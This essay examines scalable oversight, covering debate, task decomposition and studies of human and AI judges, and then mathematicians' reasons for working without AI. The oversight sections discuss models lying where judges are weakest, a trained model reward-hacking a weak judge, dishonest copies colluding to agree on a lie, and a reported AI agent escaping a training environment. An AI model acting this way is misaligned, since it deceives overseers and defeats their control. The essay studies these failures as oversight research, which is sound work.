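Some checks take a lot of time or money but little skill, a distinction that a comment on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* calls important. Finding out whether a coating lasts ten years outdoors may mean leaving it outdoors for ten years, but almost anyone can see whether it has peeled. Practicing without AI would not help people do such checks, though more money or time would.

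The World Economic Forum article's test is whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. This is therefore too strict for the first three rows. A person can judge whether a theorem is the one they wanted without being able to prove it, though they may miss the satisfaction of understanding why it is true. The test suits the last row best. It is a reasonable guide for hidden faults and research plans, but an overseer could pass it and still approve work without reading it.

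Tasks can also move up the table. With better specifications and proof tools, a reviewer who once had to search for hidden faults sometimes only has to decide what people want. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is an attempt to do something similar for broad judgements. Until that happens, an engineer who reviews AI-written code could safely forget most of Trio's syntax, but should keep finding and fixing some faults alone.

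## What scalable oversight assumes about human judges

Scalable oversight methods are meant to replace a judgement people cannot make with smaller ones they can. An overseer who cannot tell whether a research plan is sound may still be able to tell whether one experiment behind it had a control group. Developers want this mainly for training. A model learns to produce whatever is rewarded, so people's mistakes in judging its answers can become part of how it behaves. The two best-known methods, debate and task decomposition, still need a person to decide something, so they depend partly on how well that person judges.

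### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a game with five steps.

1. Two AI systems, usually copies of one model, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system made the most useful true statement.
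5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts the model accordingly.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first system then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one system has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge can decide without comparing every destination in the world, but has to know whether two weeks is soon enough.

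Debate can reduce a large question to a much smaller one. Suppose a system claims that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if the system's two figures add up to 173, at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one, and they split that half again. After ten splits only one number is left. The judge has to check the addition at each split and whether that last number is prime, which is easier than counting all the primes. For the numbers below about a billion, 30 splits are enough.

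Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. But the judge in the proof is a program that always applies its test correctly. With human judges, the method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which nobody can prove in advance. If it is harder, a model does best by telling the truth, but if judges often side with the liar, training will teach the model to lie.

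People may also lack the background to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The systems narrow it to the claim that an object is unique because it is the left adjoint of another unique object, and left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know what a left adjoint is can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and the unease is justified because such a judge depends entirely on the other system to expose a false premise.

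### Breaking a task into parts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a related idea called factored cognition, in which a person divides a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time to solve. In a version called amplification, the person divides a question into smaller ones, an AI answers them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the AI to give the combined answer directly, so it can help with harder questions in the next round. Because people's time is expensive, developers also train models to imitate how the person divides questions and combines answers.

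Decomposition relies on human judgement to choose the subquestions and to combine the answers. Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to approve a change to a payment system. They ask an AI whether the changed system charges the right amount, handles refunds, keeps card numbers secret, records each payment and rejects expired cards. The AI could answer all five questions correctly, and the engineer could still approve a change that charges customers twice whenever a connection drops, because they didn't think to ask about that.

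In a debate, the opposing system would have a reason to raise the double charge. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage of debate, which can work even when people could not have thought of the right subquestions. They also suggest training the AI that asks the subquestions to look for inconsistencies, which would give decomposition the same advantage. But as long as people choose the questions, decomposition requires more of them than debate does. Engineers probably learn which questions to ask about payments by building payment systems and seeing them fail, so holding back should matter more for decomposition than for debate.

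### One judgement or five

A decline in a judge's skill matters more when a verdict depends on more judgements. If a verdict is right only when five independent sub-judgements are all right, a judge who gets each one right 95% of the time reaches the right verdict 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If the judge's accuracy on each sub-judgement falls to 85%, the verdict is right only 44% of the time. If debate narrows the dispute to a single judgement, the same decline lowers the verdict's accuracy only from 95% to 85%.

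| What the verdict needs | Judges right 95% of the time | Judges right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 95% | 85% |
| Five judgements, all right | 77% | 44% |
| Five judgements, each by majority vote of three judges | 96% | 73% |

The last row shows that using three judges instead of one can make up for much of the lost skill, assuming the judges make unrelated mistakes. If they all learned the subject from the same AI, they may be wrong about the same things, and the vote will help much less.

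Mistakes by one person are rarely independent either. An engineer who misunderstands how refunds work will probably get several related questions wrong and the rest right. Clustered errors spoil fewer verdicts, so 44% is too pessimistic. A wrong sub-judgement also doesn't always spoil the verdict, since the other answers may expose it.

For debate, the calculation is probably too optimistic, because it treats the disputed point as a typical one. A system defending a lie will place it where the judge is weakest. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on four parts of a subject and 60% on the fifth. The judge's average is 88%, but a system that can identify the weak part can keep the dispute there, and the judge will then be right only 60% of the time. An overseer could therefore have a good average score and still be misled because of one neglected skill.

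The calculation also assumes that a dispute can be narrowed to one point. Deciding whether a drug is safe may depend on twenty weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that one system could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They concede that this works cleanly only when the pieces combine in some simple way, such as addition. Otherwise the judge also needs the skill to tell how much one bad study should change the overall picture.

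### Are people good enough judges?

Irving and colleagues took the mathematics to suggest that, above some level of judging ability, only the AI's ability limits debate. They did not claim that people are above that level. They worried in particular that people judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If one system opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other system may be unable to change the judge's mind. Their possible remedies included majority votes, giving better judges more weight and avoiding questions that people judge badly. They also thought that judges might improve with training or practice.

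"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate with a program as the judge instead of a person. The program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters revealed three pixels each, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, whereas debaters in real disputes can misstate facts.

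In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 non-experts for five experiments about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When participants instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

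This is good evidence that debate can help people on subjects they don't know. The starting figure is below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. The final figure is less encouraging, because random guessing would score 50% and more than two in five participants were still wrong. Groups that used weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

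When participants answered a related question after the debate, accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that carries over, but the change was far from statistically significant. Reading a debate may settle the question being debated without teaching the judge much about the subject.

Participants who were less confident at the start gained more from the debate. This complicates the advice to write down a diagnosis before asking the AI, because people who commit firmly to a wrong answer may resist correction. The advice still seems right for practice, but someone about to judge a debate should probably record their first view as a guess and say how sure they are.

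People may also start out trusting the AI too much. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and could discuss each question with it. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer matters most, but not overall. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

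Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight method should have to do better than accepting whatever the AI says. That gets harder as AI improves. Suppose an AI gets 990 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge is 95% accurate on both correct and incorrect answers. The judge catches nine or ten of the ten errors but also rejects about 50 correct answers. If the judge's accuracy falls to 85%, they still catch eight or nine errors but reject about 149 correct answers. In this example, the loss of skill mainly adds false alarms. An organisation may stop listening to staff who keep raising false alarms, and it then loses its oversight even though the staff could still recognise most of the errors.

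Some earlier research was more hopeful about simple methods. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. If so, the gain came partly from facts that people knew and the model did not, and this advantage shrinks as models learn more.

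Holding back cannot restore the overseer's advantage in knowledge, because a better model will have nearly all the knowledge its overseer has. Human knowledge is still useful when a model has the right information but gives a wrong answer, through carelessness or an attempt to mislead. An overseer with the same information can catch the error without knowing more than the model.

### How much the judge's strength matters

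Most research on judges of different strengths uses weaker AI models in place of people. This lets researchers run thousands of debates and vary the judge's ability, which is hard to do with human volunteers. But a weaker model may make different mistakes from a person.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play every role in a debate. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, using the Elo system from chess throughout. On a set of questions about popular misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but not better debaters. Two other sets of questions showed a similar pattern, while on a fourth, performance in either role changed little with general ability. If the pattern holds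 more widely, strengthening the judge helps oversight more than strengthening the debaters hurts it.

They then estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the overseer's general rating were 400 points below the system's, and less often against stronger systems. That is not much of a safeguard, because a judge who tossed a coin between two sides would be right half the time. Still, judging a debate looks much easier than beating an opponent, since a chess player 400 points behind would score about 9%.

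The estimate allows for oversight in stages, in which a model that has passed inspection helps to inspect a stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances of success multiply, as they do for the five sub-judgements in the worked example. The estimate also comes from fitted trends, and Engels and colleagues assume that the two debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge.

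In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training a model for a long time against a fallible judge. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was slightly higher (74.7% versus 72.6%).

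When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the model exploited it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. So a better procedure can sometimes compensate for a weaker judge. In early runs without word limits, though, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left critics less room to explain a subtle mistake.

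Another way to protect a weak judge is to have the advisers settle most of the argument themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI advisers look for the point that caused their disagreement, and let each change its answer. A weaker AI judge then checked the result if they agreed, or chose between them if they didn't. On difficult questions from several expert-level tests, including GPQA, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate.

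A formula in the paper shows why this should help weak judges most. Ignoring small terms, the judge's accuracy is A + D × q, where A is the chance that the advisers agree on the right answer, D is the chance that they still disagree at the end, and q is the chance that the judge then picks the right side. In ordinary debate the advisers always disagree, so accuracy is q. If A is 50% and D is 20%, there is a 30% chance that the advisers agree on a wrong answer. Collaboration would then raise the accuracy of a judge with q at 55% to 61%, but lower that of a judge with q at 95% to 69%. Collaboration gives higher accuracy than debate when the judge is less reliable than the advisers are when they agree.

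This method would make fading human skill less harmful, but only because the judge has less to do. The formula assumes that the judge almost always accepts an answer when the advisers agree, so the judge would rarely catch the error in the 30% of cases where both are wrong. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. That is reasonable if the aim is to get correct answers from honest systems, but it is a serious gap if the judge is there to catch dishonest ones, because two copies of a dishonest model could agree on a lie.

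None of these studies follows judges as their skill fades. Carro and colleagues measured people before and after a single debate, and Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by using a smaller AI model. A smaller model is a poor substitute for an engineer who has stopped writing code, because the engineer may forget the details but keep a good general sense of what can go wrong. If the paradox of supervision extends to debate, people who rely on AI all day should become worse at judging AI debates. Researchers could test this by having engineers judge debates about code with known faults, randomly assigning half the engineers to work without AI one day a week, and testing everyone again a year later.

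### When AI is far ahead of people

Even if holding back makes people better judges, the improvement may be too small to matter. A chess player who trains from a rating of 1,500 to 1,700 has improved a lot. But against Stockfish, rated 3,641, the Elo formula predicts that their expected score would rise only from about one point in 225,000 games to one in 71,000. If AI becomes that superior in every subject, and overseeing it is similar to playing against it, an overseer who gives up better answers to stay sharp gets no useful benefit in return.

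Judging a contest can take less skill than playing in it. Irving and colleagues point out that a novice can see who won a game of Go between two far stronger players by checking the rules and counting the score. This answers the claim that people can't oversee an AI more capable than they are, but it doesn't show that practice is worthwhile, because anyone who knows the rules and can count could judge the game. Practice matters only for questions that a skilled person can judge but a novice can't.

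The framework that Engels and colleagues use covers all these cases. In it, performance at a task improves with general ability only once that ability passes some minimum, and it stops improving when it reaches a ceiling. In these terms, the objection is that people are below the minimum, or soon will be, for the judgements that matter most.

The evidence is mixed. Non-experts gained from debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, so they were not below the minimum on those topics. But those questions had settled answers that a patient reader could have looked up, and more capable models now exist. In Kenton's experiment, a stronger judge resisted a model trying to fool it for longer, but the gap between judge and model was small, since the judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself and the model at its best solved about 75%. Nobody has tested people on a gap like the one between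 a club chess player and Stockfish. For systems that far ahead, and for questions that debate cannot reduce to something simple, the objection may well be right.

AI assistance could help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simple form of this, in which one AI proposes a solution, another criticises it, and a weaker AI decides whether the solution is correct. On programming and logic problems, the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, reducing how often judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, so a full debate may often be unnecessary.

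The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less for itself once it had seen a criticism. It summarised the criticism instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the behaviour closely resembles automation bias in people. A human judge with an AI critic would need enough skill to test a specific claim, for instance by running the input that supposedly breaks a program, and would have to keep testing claims even after the critic had been right many times.

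Replacing the human judge with a trusted but weaker AI seems less promising. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same kind of debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges were more accurate than the people throughout, so an organisation that only wants correct answers might still prefer them. But someone has to decide whether to trust an AI judge, and on questions without known answers, that means comparing its verdicts with those of people who understand the subject. The main effect of assistance is therefore that fewer people need this skill, with a smaller reduction in how skilled they must be.

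### Limiting how far ahead AI gets

Another response to a large gap is to stop it from growing. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. They present these limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* as a way for people to keep control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

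Under this proposal, developers would delay building a more capable AI, whereas an overseer who holds back chooses not to consult one that already exists. The two kinds of restraint could support each other. If the limit depends on human ability, keeping people skilled is a way to allow the use of more capable AI, and even a small improvement in overseers could have some value. A decline in their skill should likewise tighten the limit, although the proposal as reported mentions only loosening it.

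Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that did not. The proposal would also have drawbacks for companies. In September, OpenAI temporarily halted both training and tests of its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of an isolated training environment. OpenAI says the halt set it back against competitors.

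They would also need a way to measure the gap. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers can use it to compare their models, and published OpenAI's scores as a first step. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's scores but listed several drawbacks. Developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so the score misses much of what makes a finished model capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit based on it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

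In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the speed of the best ones (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, and the gap between AI and its judges would keep growing, but more slowly.

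Perplexity also measures only the model's side of the gap. If engineers who review AI-written code become worse at finding faults, the gap widens even if the model stays the same. A company serious about limiting its models relative to people would have to test its overseers as regularly as its models, sometimes without AI and sometimes with the usual AI critics and debates.

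## Mathematicians who work without AI for the sake of understanding

Pure mathematicians who avoid using AI usually do so to understand why theorems are true, rather than to get better at catching the AI's mistakes.

In 2026 AI began answering mathematicians' questions faster than they could absorb the answers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that by early December, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems that fully solved about 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

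On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, and nobody has read it through (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). The groups behind Lean and its main library confirmed within a day that it was correct. But Alpöge released no paper explaining the argument, which would fill about 60,000 pages (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

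### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

A small example shows how knowing a theorem differs from understanding it. The differences between the consecutive cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, and a third round of subtraction gives 6 and 6. The third round always gives 6, however far the list of cubes continues. A reader who takes this on trust knows a theorem but probably has no idea why the number is 6.

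This happens because each round of subtraction lowers the highest power of n by one and multiplies its coefficient by the old power. Starting from n³, the first round gives (n + 1)³ − n³ = 3n² + 3n + 1, the second gives 6n + 6, and the third gives 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. Someone who understands this can predict without calculating that four rounds on n⁴ will give 24. They can also see why the argument doesn't apply to the powers of two. The differences between 2, 4, 8 and 16 are 2, 4 and 8, so subtraction produces the same sequence.

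The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), describes understanding in terms of abilities like these. A person who understands why something is true can explain it in their own words and find the right reasons in similar cases. Hills argues that testimony (learning something by taking another person's word for it) can give someone a fact, and even the reason for it, without giving them these abilities. A student could memorise "each round lowers the power by one" and still be unable to use it.

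Taking someone's word can still be the right way to decide what to believe. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that if another person is more likely than you to find the truth, their belief should replace your own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Zagzebski was writing about people, but the same reasoning seems to apply to Lean. If Lean verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician who had doubted the hypothesis should drop those doubts, but would understand no more about prime numbers than before.

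Proofs traditionally let mathematicians avoid relying on testimony because, as De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, anyone can in principle check a proof alone. They distinguish intelligible proofs, whose ideas experts can grasp and share, from formal proofs, which spell out every inference so that a machine can check it. The article's title goes too far in suggesting that a proof nobody understands achieves nothing, because people now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But the distinction is useful, and so far mathematicians have only a formal proof.

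The Fields Medallist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding of it. He discussed the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 by having a computer check a huge number of cases. The proof caused a controversy. Thurston thought this had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people accepted it was true but still wanted to understand it. A forum commenter, nicf, agrees and thinks people often misremember the episode as a refusal to believe a computer.

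Many mathematicians share Thurston's view. One reports in the Boston Review that nine out of ten grant proposals their department sent to the US National Science Foundation in a single year had the word "understand" in the abstract. The writer admits that this may partly reflect what mathematicians think sounds respectable.

### Can an explanation hand understanding over?

Zagzebski argues in *On Epistemology* (2009) that nobody can give understanding to someone else directly. A good teacher can only recreate the conditions in which a student might come to understand. This is probably right about beginners, but how much work a person has to do depends on what they already know. Someone who has studied calculus needs only one sentence about the cubes: taking differences is a lot like differentiating, and the third derivative of x³ is 6. They did most of the work years earlier, on other problems.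 A child who has just learned to subtract might need an afternoon with pencil and paper.

Thurston had seen in his own career that a correct proof can leave other mathematicians with little understanding. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, a little like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising others to stay out, because they thought he was answering all its good questions. Thurston believed that plenty remained. He came to think that his papers had been too hard for outsiders to follow, and that people wanted personal understanding more than answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others learn to think about them, and a community grew up around the subject.

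AI could have the same effect on many fields at once, and its proofs are often harder to learn from than Thurston's were. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* reports that Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, finds them frustrating to read. A model may spend pages on something obvious to any mathematician and then cover the hardest part of the argument in a few sentences. Readers also learn little about what the model tried that failed. Human authors usually leave out their failed attempts too, but colleagues can ask about them. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with even a summary of what the model had tried.

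These are faults in the explanations, and AI companies may be able to fix them. Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing proofs until each theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him. AI could probably do much of this work too. If it learns to explain its proofs clearly, mathematicians will have less reason to avoid it, and the remaining case for holding back will depend on what they gain from trying to prove theorems themselves.

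### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people from ten countries met at Leiden University to discuss how machines were changing mathematical research. A working group of 16 then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

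The working group began with what mathematicians value, noting that a proof gives both certainty and an understanding of why its conclusion is true. Besides theorems, mathematics produces "understanding, clarity, and judgment" in the people who do it, often through research they direct themselves. People need this expert knowledge to use mathematics effectively and to ask significant new questions. The working group warns that some understanding of the field "may be permanently lost in the process of automation".

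They use "autonomy" to mean mathematicians' control over the direction and methods of their research, and they worry that technology companies will draw people towards problems that suit machines and away from those that experts consider deep. This concern is separate from whether mathematicians work without AI, since someone could choose every question freely and still have an AI answer all of them.

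The Declaration recommends that individuals say which tools they used, credit earlier work and take full responsibility for correctness. The working group also asks mathematicians to think about which tools to use, "or whether to use them at all", and to consider whether the field's values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". This is the closest the Declaration comes to recommending holding back, but the delay could come from choosing a smaller or non-commercial system, and understanding is only one of those values.

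The Declaration leaves each mathematician to decide whether and how to use AI. Universiteit Leiden's own summary, *Leiden Declaration* (2026), describes it as a call for clear community norms. The Declaration's most direct protection for understanding is a suggestion that professional organisations might require a human description of the central arguments in any machine-produced proof. A mathematician could meet that requirement by letting the AI find the proof and then studying it.

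In September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to another of the field's most famous problems, 25 Fields medallists signed a stronger statement. As Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, they complained of a "severe misalignment" between the aims of AI companies and those of mathematicians. They said the main goal is conceptual understanding and solving problems is a means to it, and they feared that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

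### Scholze's practice

Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn, goes further than the Declaration he praised. In a statement published in the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he said that mathematical ideas, "like children, must be nurtured and grow over the years". He does not want AI to educate his children, so he thinks about his mathematical ideas without it. He avoids reading AI-generated text as far as he can.

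Thinking alone and avoiding AI-generated text are separate habits. Scholze gives up a quick answer by thinking alone, but he can still look at one later. Avoiding AI-generated text means he also gives up most of what he could learn from AI proofs, unless somebody rewrites them. He missed little when few AI results mattered, but he misses more with every important theorem that AI proves first. Colleagues will presumably explain the best ideas to him, so avoiding AI text is easier for someone of his standing than for a student with few contacts.

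Scholze's comparison with children suggests a possible effect of AI that the chess and school experiments could not measure, because they lasted weeks and used problems with known answers. A research idea may start out vague and take years to become precise enough to state as a question. An AI that immediately proves the first precise version could end this process before the mathematician has worked out what they wanted to ask. But the comparison is not evidence that ideas grow better without AI, and a quick answer to a bad first version could help the mathematician find a better one.

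Tao is less strict. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI makes his work "richer and broader", with more graphics, code and literature searches, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. But he still does the core of his mathematics with pen and paper. This lets him benefit from AI on tasks that teach him little, provided he is right about which tasks those are.

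Enjoyment matters too. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Arpan Sadhukhan writes that he can feel the difference in the few papers where he relied heavily on AI. He enjoys discovering an idea even if others already know it, but is happier if it seems to be new. Holding back can preserve the pleasure of discovery, but not the added pleasure of novelty if an AI has already published the result. As djbinder points out, Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines get, but once a machine has proved a theorem, mathematicians can no longer be the first to prove it.

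Mathematicians who hold back from using AI do less harm to other people than doctors who hold back. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Tasmin, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, agrees with a friend that a doctor would be wrong to refuse an AI that made diagnoses faster and more accurate. But most pure mathematics directly affects only other mathematicians, so mathematicians have no comparable duty to produce it as fast as possible. The exception is work with a likely use, such as error correction for quantum computers. Pure results sometimes turn out to be useful decades later, but a delay of a few months would rarely matter much.

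### The case for letting AI go first

Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, agrees with most of the declaration's values but thinks its recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than those values. In Bachman's view, rules about credit, authorship and journals suit a world in which proofs are scarce and people write them. Bachman objects in particular to accepting a delay, because that puts the habits of mathematicians ahead of the growth of knowledge. Bachman suggests that faster progress may mean individuals lose some credit.

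Much of that criticism is fair. Demanding that only people get credit, for example, does little to help anyone understand a proof. But understanding is more than a professional custom, because if nobody understands a theorem well enough to see what to ask next, people will have to leave the choice of questions to AI as well.

In June 2026, Bachman also asked what mathematicians should do with a proof too long for anyone to read, and imagined a ten-billion-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The real proof arrived five months later. Requiring a human description of the main argument is a partial answer, but only if the proof has one short enough to describe. If some theorems are true only because of an enormous number of unrelated cases, nobody will ever understand them the way they understand the cubes. Holding back would not help, because there would be no short reason for a person to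 find.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should preserve the ability to understand mathematics, but not leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. The aim is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) makes fun of a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". G. H. Hardy could have said the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who sent him pages of strange new identities.

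Aaronson has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's papers, they could do all sorts of new things with them. On this view, AI has given people more to understand than they have ever had. Roman Sauer's reaction is an early sign of how that might work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a trick he has used several times, of replacing a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found that trick, and two papers built on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and learned that his idea applied more widely than he had known.

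Other mathematicians use AI to understand mathematics as well as to prove theorems. Baker (2026) reports in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that AI has helped him better understand ideas that interest him. Even Tasmin, who thinks mathematicians should for now stop asking AI for new theorems, finds it helpful for deciphering and learning mathematics. But few mathematicians have yet described in detail what they learned from a finished AI proof, and large numbers of AI results began appearing only months ago.

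Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, declined to sign the September statement. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he describes a spectrum with mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand at one end and those who seek understanding in order to solve problems at the other. He doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. Those who mainly love solving problems might have an even stronger reason to hold back, because an AI's answer takes away the activity they enjoy.

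Tasmin also thinks that if people had an oracle that answered every mathematical question correctly, they would understand less mathematics and talk to each other about it less. This would be a defect of human psychology, since nothing would stop them from studying the answers. The worry seems realistic, given the chess players who kept pressing the button. But it applies to people who stop at the answer, which Baker and Sauer did not do.

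### Struggle first or answer first?

Gowers also describes how he learned from a failed attempt. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which includes the claim that two positive cubes never add up to another cube. He wrote out the differences between consecutive cubes and looked for a reason why none of them was a cube. He then took differences of the differences, and eventually discovered the pattern described above, that repeated subtraction reduces the nth powers to a constant. He made no progress on the theorem, but when he later studied difference sequences at school, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

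His struggle did not give him full understanding either, because he had found the pattern by experiment and needed the lesson to learn the reason for it. He came to the lesson with a question he already cared about and had spent hours with the examples. He warns that after half a century the story is partly a reconstruction, and he was not a typical child.

Working on a problem without AI can also go on too long. Miek Messerschmidt, a mathematician in Johannesburg, gave Claude a problem he had failed to solve, and it found a solution within 30 minutes. He told Coda Story that this disconcerted him, but that he was also glad he could stop pursuing an approach that led nowhere. By then he presumably knew what made the problem hard, so he could learn more from the solution than if he had asked Claude on the first day.

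Nobody seems to have compared the two orders of work in research mathematicians. The judgement in the table is based on these cases and on the experiments with chess players and students, which mostly favour trying before getting help.

| What the mathematician has afterwards | Answer, then study | Struggle, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the theorem is true | Yes | Yes |
| Grasp of each step | Yes, if the proof is readable | Yes, and the key step is easier to spot |
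| Knowledge of which approaches fail, and why | Only if someone recorded them | Yes, for those they tried |
| Ability to use the idea elsewhere | Only with further practice | More likely, but practice still helps |
| Ideas they would never have had alone | Many | Fewer, because each takes longer |
| Discoveries along the way | Few | Sometimes, like Gowers's pattern |

The order matters less if the person studying the answer does some of the work they would have done while struggling with the problem. They can stop before the crucial step and try to guess it, or remove one of the theorem's assumptions and find where the proof breaks. With the cubes, they could try the same method on the powers of two. This is harder than it sounds, because each step looks natural in a finished proof.

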